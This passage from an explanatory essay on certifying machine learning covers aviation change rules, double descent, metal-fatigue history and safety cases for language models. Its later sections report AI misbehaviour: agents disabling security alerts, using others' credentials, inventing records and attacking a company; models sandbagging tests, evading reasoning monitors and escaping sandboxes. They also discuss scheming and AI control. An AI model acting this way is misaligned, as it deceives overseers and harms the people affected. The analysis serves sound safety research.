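The plan fixes the tests, and each new version still has to pass them. If a change falls outside the plan or a version fails a test, the manufacturer has to follow the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for a significant change.

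A similar plan for the runway network might allow retraining on new images from the same camera, with the same architecture and a fresh test set each time. Every version would be frozen before release, so the plan would not conflict with EASA's exclusion of continuous learning. European aviation rules let approved design organisations approve minor design changes themselves, but retraining a network that helps to land an aircraft would probably count as a major change.

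Repeated updates increase the amount of test data each version needs. If ten successive versions were all slightly worse than the limit and each was tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 53,000 error-free images per version, or 530,000 in total. A plan for yearly retraining should therefore specify where the test images will come from.

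### LM-07 and the experiments on double descent

No plan of this kind covers a change in the theory. Such a change affects EASA's Objective LM-07, whose advice about network size relies on a textbook idea that later experiments complicated.

The idea concerns what happens when a developer trains the same kind of network on many different training sets. *Bias* is the distance between the average of their predictions and the right answer, and *variance* is how widely individual predictions scatter around that average. For squared error, and leaving aside noise in the answers,

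average error = bias² + variance

If the right score for an image is 1 and three networks give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the bias is 0.2 and the variance is about 0.007. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, or about 0.047. According to the textbook account, larger models have less bias and more variance, so the error on new data falls and then rises in a U shape as the model grows.

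LM-07 requires the applicant to account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a model family, and to show that training is reproducible. The accompanying guidance recommends a model complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance becomes high.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed that the U-shaped curve of test error can be only the first part of a longer curve. They trained simplified networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of adjustable features. The test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training image and was useless on new ones. With more features the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern *double descent*.

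Their explanation is that a model at the peak has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so the function it learns is far from smooth. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks. In one experiment they trained a standard image network at many widths on small photographs, with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. The test error peaked at the widths that could just fit the training set. They located the peak with a measure called *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples n that a training procedure T can fit almost perfectly:

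EMC(T) = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

The peak appears when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. Adding data can move the peak too. Some translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger set had brought them close to the peak.

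Belkin and colleagues expect a yes/no classifier to need at least as many weights as training images to fit them all, so a runway network with about a million weights could be near the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that near this point, small changes to the model or its training can have unexpected effects. The developer should therefore check that adding the snow images has not made the network worse on clear runways.

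### What the experiments refute

The experiments refute the claim that making a model larger always makes it worse once it is large enough to overfit. They do not contradict the equation above, which is an identity. The experiments measure total error, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that total error can fall while variance is still rising, so finding out how variance changes requires measuring it directly.

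*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which bias fell steadily as networks grew, while variance rose and then fell. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) traced the peak and the later fall mainly to label noise and random starting weights, in a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. If practical networks behave the same way, a very large network may be more reproducible than a medium-sized one, which is the opposite of what LM-07's guidance suggests.

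But "bigger is always better" would be an equally poor rule. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) gives an example in which double descent occurs but the best model does not fit its training data exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak, and that the peak is weaker when the labels are clean. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and that the number of weights may be a bad measure of complexity.

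The explanation of the effect is also still changing. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the effect is neither new nor specific to neural networks, since researchers described it three decades ago and it also occurs in linear models. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) derives it from a phase transition, an abrupt change of behaviour like freezing, in the training process. A certifier who rewrote the guidance to fit one of these accounts might soon have to rewrite it again.

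LM-07 itself remains largely valid. Under it, applicants should account for the trade-off, and the guidance is to estimate bias and variance by resampling and compare models on validation data. These methods work whatever the shape of the curve. The runway developer could train ten networks at each of four sizes and report how often the ten networks of each size disagree. An applicant who instead wrote "we chose a small network because a larger one would have higher variance" now has an unanswered defeater in their argument.

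The guidance for the related Objective LM-08 has a worse problem, because it measures bias as the mean of the training error and variance as the statistical variance of the training error. On a literal reading, both are zero for the runway network, as they would be for a network that had memorised a million random labels.

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes the draft's wider scope but does not mention LM-07 or the bias-variance trade-off, so it is unclear whether the draft changes this advice. Since the formal rulemaking builds on Issue 02, an applicant should be ready to justify a network's size with measurements under either version.

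### How aviation certified metal before it understood fatigue

Aviation regulators have certified products on incomplete theory before. Metal can crack under repeated loads that are each far smaller than the load that would break it at once. Engineers knew about this *fatigue* long before they could predict how fast a crack would grow.

In January and April 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights, killing 56 people. Investigators repeatedly pressurised another Comet's cabin in a water tank until it burst, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Yet de Havilland's own test section had survived about 18,000 pressurisations. The company had earlier loaded that section well beyond normal pressure. This stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points and delayed cracking there, so the section, like a reused test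 set, no longer represented the product.

From 1956, without waiting for a complete theory, US regulators let aircraft manufacturers use *fail-safe* design, in which the remaining structure must carry specified loads after one main part has failed. This doesn't require anyone to predict when the part will fail, but someone has to find the damage before the rest gives way. In 1977 a Boeing 707 with a fail-safe tail lost its right tailplane near Lusaka, and all six people on board died. A fatigue crack had broken the main part, and the remaining structure did not hold long enough for scheduled inspections to reveal the failure.

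By then engineers had a useful law of crack growth, which Paris and colleagues had developed in the early 1960s:

crack growth per load cycle = C · (ΔK)^m

ΔK combines the change in stress with the length of the crack. Engineers fit C and m to tests on metal samples, so the law is empirical, much like a scaling law for neural networks. In 1978 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a *damage-tolerance* rule, which requires manufacturers to assume that cracks will occur, work out how they grow, and schedule inspections to find them in time. Manufacturers could still use the older method of retiring parts after a fixed life where damage tolerance was impractical, as with landing gear.

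Suppose the law predicts that a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to a dangerous length. Inspecting every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If each inspection independently has a one in ten chance of missing the crack, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. If the crack grows twice as fast as predicted, inspectors still have one or two chances to find it, and the risk of missing it rises to between one in 100 and one in ten. That is a serious loss of protection, but it leaves operators time to discover that the prediction was wrong and inspect more often.

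### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can find a crack early because it passes through a harmless stage that they can measure, but a fault in the runway network has no such stage. If the network fails in low sun on a wet runway, it has done so since it entered service, and recordings from other conditions will not show the fault developing.

Results also transfer better for metal than for neural networks. Samples of one alloy behave similarly enough that laboratory tests can support predictions about a wing, with an allowance for scatter. A retrained network is more like a new alloy, because the developer cannot assume that it has the same weaknesses as the old network.

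Engineers can also increase the safety margin of a metal part by lowering the stress on it. If the crack-growth exponent m is 4, halving the stress makes a crack of a given length grow sixteen times more slowly. No comparable rule is known for neural networks. More data or more weights may lower the average error, but neither guarantees an improvement in any particular condition, and near the peak of double descent either could increase the error.

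The comparison works better for the landing system than for the network inside it. A monitor that uses satellite navigation and can order a go-around resembles the spare structure in a fail-safe tail, because it limits the harm even if nobody predicted when the network would fail. Operators can test the monitor on a schedule by feeding it deliberately wrong answers, so a broken monitor does not go unnoticed until the network fails.

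## Guarantees and safety cases for large language models

Unlike a landing system, a general-purpose large language model usually has no single task, known operating limits or safe fallback. The same model may answer medical questions, write programs and work as an *agent*, carrying out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the guarantees described so far either don't apply to such a system or cover only a small part of what it does.

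### Why the earlier methods weaken

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. No verifier can check them all, and proving from examples that even a small transformer is exactly right can take exponentially many examples. The binomial bound still holds for prompts drawn independently from a fixed source. But users change what they ask as they discover what a model can do, and some search for prompts that make it misbehave.

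The missing specification is probably a bigger problem. An image either shows a runway or doesn't, but an explanation of how to break into a server may be useful to the server's owner and dangerous in anyone else's hands, even if the prompt and the answer are identical. Compression bounds don't help, because they limit a model's error in predicting the next token, not the harm its answers do. A safety case also has to name the context of use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and a model that anyone can use for almost anything hardly has one.

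When a language model can use tools, its mistakes can become actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it applied a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to monitoring notifications as well. Long tasks give an agent many chances to make such mistakes. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a harmful mistake, a task of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of including at least one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after it failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured.

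Developers also replace models quickly. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission. A safety case for GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been a poor guide to its successor.

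### Models that recognise tests

Test results are evidence about a model's behavior in deployment only if the model behaves similarly when tested. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, puts that assumption in doubt. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

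Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI studied models with high rates of *metagaming*, which roughly means reasoning about how they are being tested or graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because they treated a test's warnings as artificial obstacles that the tester wanted them to get past. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test help explain the gap. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. But a certifier needs a failure rate rather than a ranking, and can't assume that a test will also overestimate the next model's failure rate.

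Suppose a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 3,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so they support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the results set no limit on its failure rate in service. The developer also has to know what share the model recognised, which is difficult if its output doesn't show this.

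OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by having models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. For agents, a second language model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is a test, and OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Guaranteed safe AI

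Another approach is to describe the system's surroundings mathematically instead of predicting the model's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the environment changes and how the system's actions affect it;
- a *safety specification*, which states what counts as acceptable in terms of the world model;
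- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system sets the inflow to a water tank that must never hold more than 100 cubic metres. The world model might be

level in an hour = level now + inflow − outflow

with an outflow of between 2 and 5 cubic metres. The verifier takes the worst case, an outflow of 2, and permits an inflow only if the level would stay at or below 100. When the tank holds 95 cubic metres, it rejects any inflow above 7. The AI could be a language model of any size, because the verifier checks its proposal and never analyses its weights.

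If a blocked pipe stopped the outflow completely, a permitted inflow of 7 would raise the level to 102. The proof would still be valid, but it assumes that pipes don't block. Under the formula for conservative claims in the earlier section on safety cases, an assessor with 1% doubt about the world model can't claim a chance of overflow below about 1% unless something else limits the harm.

This objection is much more serious for a chatbot. A proof that its answers never contribute to a death would need a world model that covers what readers do with them. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases for more capable models, Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the objection by arguing that the world model need not be complete. They say the detail required depends on the specification and on how people will use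 the system, and that where possible the model should err on the side of including too many possible effects. This is convincing for a water tank and perhaps for an electricity grid, but nobody knows which details can safely be left out for a general-purpose chatbot.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. An AI system could satisfy the tank's limit by shutting off the inflow and leaving a town without water, so someone has to think of adding a minimum level. It is unclear how to write a specification at all for a requirement such as "do not help anyone build a weapon".

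In *Safeguarded AI*, a statement of research aims from May 2026, Ammann suggests some ways to reduce these problems. A specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. AI tools could help people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions, and the people affected could deliberate about which risks are acceptable. During operation, a monitor could check whether observations still fit the world model, which might catch the blocked pipe before the tank overflows. Ammann expects that people would mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they can audit. A few pages of assumptions are easier to review than billions of weights, but a reviewer can still overlook a requirement that nobody wrote down.

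### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started a programme based on this idea in mid-2024. Its budget was £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in 2025. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers", like the one that checks the inflow to the tank.

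In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine-learning part of the plan because the programme's director had come to expect that no applicant would succeed. Ordinary AI development would probably supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

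ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their subjects include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new goal is narrower but more achievable, because engineers can specify a program far more completely than a conversation. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military programme in which formally verified components withstood repeated attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. However, verifying a program that an AI wrote does not verify the AI itself. A language model's safety case might benefit most directly from a verified *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, because that proof would hold however the agent behaved.

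### Compact proofs of model performance

Some researchers try to prove properties of the model itself. The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs based on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a trained network. They used transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest of K numbers.

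Suppose a model of this kind reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking every input takes 64^4 runs, or about 17 million. Suppose researchers then discover that the model mainly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 2,016 pairs of a largest number and a smaller one, a program can calculate the most that the smaller number could reduce the right answer's lead over other answers. If the largest number gives the right answer a lead of 5, and each of the other three can reduce it by at most 1.5, the lead is always at least 0.5 and the model is right. If each could reduce it by 2, the proof would fail, even if no real input combined all three worst cases.

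Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on accuracy in this general way and found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better allows shorter proofs. They could also use the bounds to judge their explanations, because less faithful explanations gave looser bounds. They could not greatly shorten the part of the proof that covers what each attended number adds to the output, and they learned nothing new from the proofs about how the models work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work in the same framework by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

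The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is the part of a network's behaviour that no explanation covers. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. If the effects are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 1. A worst-case bound has to cover the case where they all point the same way, which gives 100. Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate what typically happens. Practical language models also contain types of layer that these small transformers lack.

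### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on estimates of this kind. A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity from a network's structure, treating parts of the network as independent unless there is a known reason not to.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 internal terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and an output above 500 triggers a harmful action. A worst-case proof can't rule out the action, because the sum could be 10,000. Random sampling would need about 3.5 million runs, on average, to produce it once. A heuristic argument can estimate its probability without any runs. If the terms are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 100, so 500 is five standard deviations above the mean and the probability is about one in 3.5 million. But if a hidden feature made all the terms change together, the harmful action would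 happen half the time, so the estimate's reliability depends on how thorough the search for such features is.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) long-term plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. As a step towards this, ARC has proposed the *matching sampling principle*. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as a conjecture that an algorithm exploiting a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC acknowledges that the explanation behind the estimate might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A certifier would therefore have to trust the algorithm that reads the explanation.

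The latest results are for networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that are significantly more accurate than random sampling when these networks are wide. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network, without running the network on particular inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, which the algorithm can use for the next layer.

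Trained networks are the next step and likely to be much harder, because training makes parts of a network depend on one another. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related worry about *scheming*, in which a model secretly works towards goals its developers did not intend. An algorithm that searches for explanations has to put effort into explaining scheming even when scheming doesn't affect the model's measured performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. In a 2026 reply, ARC claims to have much clearer answers than a year earlier but doesn't promise that critics will find them comforting.

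Researchers also have no settled account of when to trust a heuristic estimate. *Research update* explains why ARC researchers rejected one attempt to formalise the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the research agenda an ambitious bet.

### Estimating rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the narrower, more easily tested problem of how often a model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next, given a source of prompts. If this happens once in a billion prompts, random sampling needs about three billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

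Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested newer methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their own method splits a rare event into stages. Write s for a score that measures how close the model is to producing the token, and choose rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to the level at which it does. Then

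P(token) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) · …

If each stage has a probability of one in ten, nine stages give a combined probability of one in a billion. Taking 1,000 samples at each stage requires 9,000 in total, plus some computation to create new samples that have already passed the earlier thresholds. The method draws these new samples from a fitted model of the network's internal values, so the estimate will be biased if the fit is poor.

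An older method from Wu and Hilton splits each internal state into two pieces and recombines pieces from different prompts, turning 10,000 recorded states into 100 million artificial ones. The method treats the two pieces as independent, which tends to make its estimates too high. Methods that search for triggering prompts often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would usually prefer that tendency, but it does not guarantee an upper bound.

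| Method | Models covered | Result | Cost | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | One attention layer, picking the largest of K numbers | A lower bound on accuracy | Below that of checking every input, with a looser bound for less faithful explanations | Proof |
| Mechanistic estimates (Alignment Research Center) | Wide networks with random weights | Smaller average error than random sampling | One calculation through the layers, with no sample inputs | Estimate |
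| Rare-output estimates (Parulekar and Liu) | Transformers with one, two or four layers | Probabilities down to one in a billion, with errors that vary by method | Far below the billions of runs that random sampling needs | Estimate |

Of these, the rare-output experiments come closest to a practical safety question, but they concern single tokens. An agent could disable a security system through countless sequences of tokens and actions, and the developer would still need a realistic source of prompts.

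### How developers argue for safety now

Since none of these methods covers a leading commercial model, developers rely on other arguments. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers currently use mainly the first three.

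**Inability** is the simplest argument, but developers are losing it as models become more capable. OpenAI's safety report places GPT-6.2 Astra at the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI can't argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber skills. In other fields, the argument depends on tests that reveal everything a model can do. On biological threats, thezvi reads OpenAI's results as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside assessor, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of these tests and did worse on them, deliberately or not. Anthropic had already assumed in its sketches that a model might hide its abilities in tests, so its developers could not rule out dangerous abilities.

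Safeguards are easier to examine because engineers design them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, meant to compensate for one another's failures. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is another layer, but GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. Failed escape attempts also can't be used to estimate how often the safeguards fail, because the attackers' choices are not a random sample.

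Alignment evidence is meant to show that a model tries to do what people intend. OpenAI uses fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings disprove a claim of perfect behaviour, but a search that finds nothing does not establish an upper limit on how often misbehaviour happens. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on containment at that stage.

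Outside assessors may help check safety claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an assessment in which six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Even if all four are true, someone still has to judge whether the model will behave the same way outside OpenAI.

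### Turning practices into a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has planned research on safety cases for models more advanced than today's, focusing on loss of control. AISI says that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, the most advanced models available. Among other things, researchers don't know how to state the top-level claim, how to measure confidence in the arguments or how far test results generalise.

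OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, suggests that little of this has changed. OpenAI wants every developer to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models show new behaviour as they become more capable.

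The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block further work, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release. thezvi's summary also lists written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a check that the list of remaining risks is complete.

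thezvi calls the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi worries about relying on a list of risks, and would count any attempted misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. The doubt seems justified. The practices resemble DO-178C's process objectives, but DO-178C applies to software whose requirements engineers can write down and test.

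The table separates what supports some typical claims in such a case.

| Claim | Theory | Tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails on at most one task in 10,000 from a fixed source | The binomial bound | An error-free run of about 30,000 independent tasks | That the tasks match real use and the model behaves the same in both |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | None | Attempts by experts and other models to draw the skill out | That the model did its best |
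| The sandbox contains the model | Proofs about parts of the software, where they exist | Attempted escapes | That future models won't find a way the testers missed |
| The monitor notices harmful actions | The binomial bound, for known kinds of action | Staged examples | That real attempts look like the staged ones |
| The model doesn't try to subvert safeguards | None | Training records, searches for misbehaviour and internal use | That good behaviour carries over to new situations |
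| The list of risks is complete | None | Past incidents | Nearly all of it |

Theory helps most with the narrowest claims. A developer could strengthen the sandbox claim with existing verification methods, and could support the claim about a fixed source of tasks with enough independent tests. No comparable method exists for the claims about skills and intentions, and more tests of the same kind won't help much if the model can distinguish them from real use.
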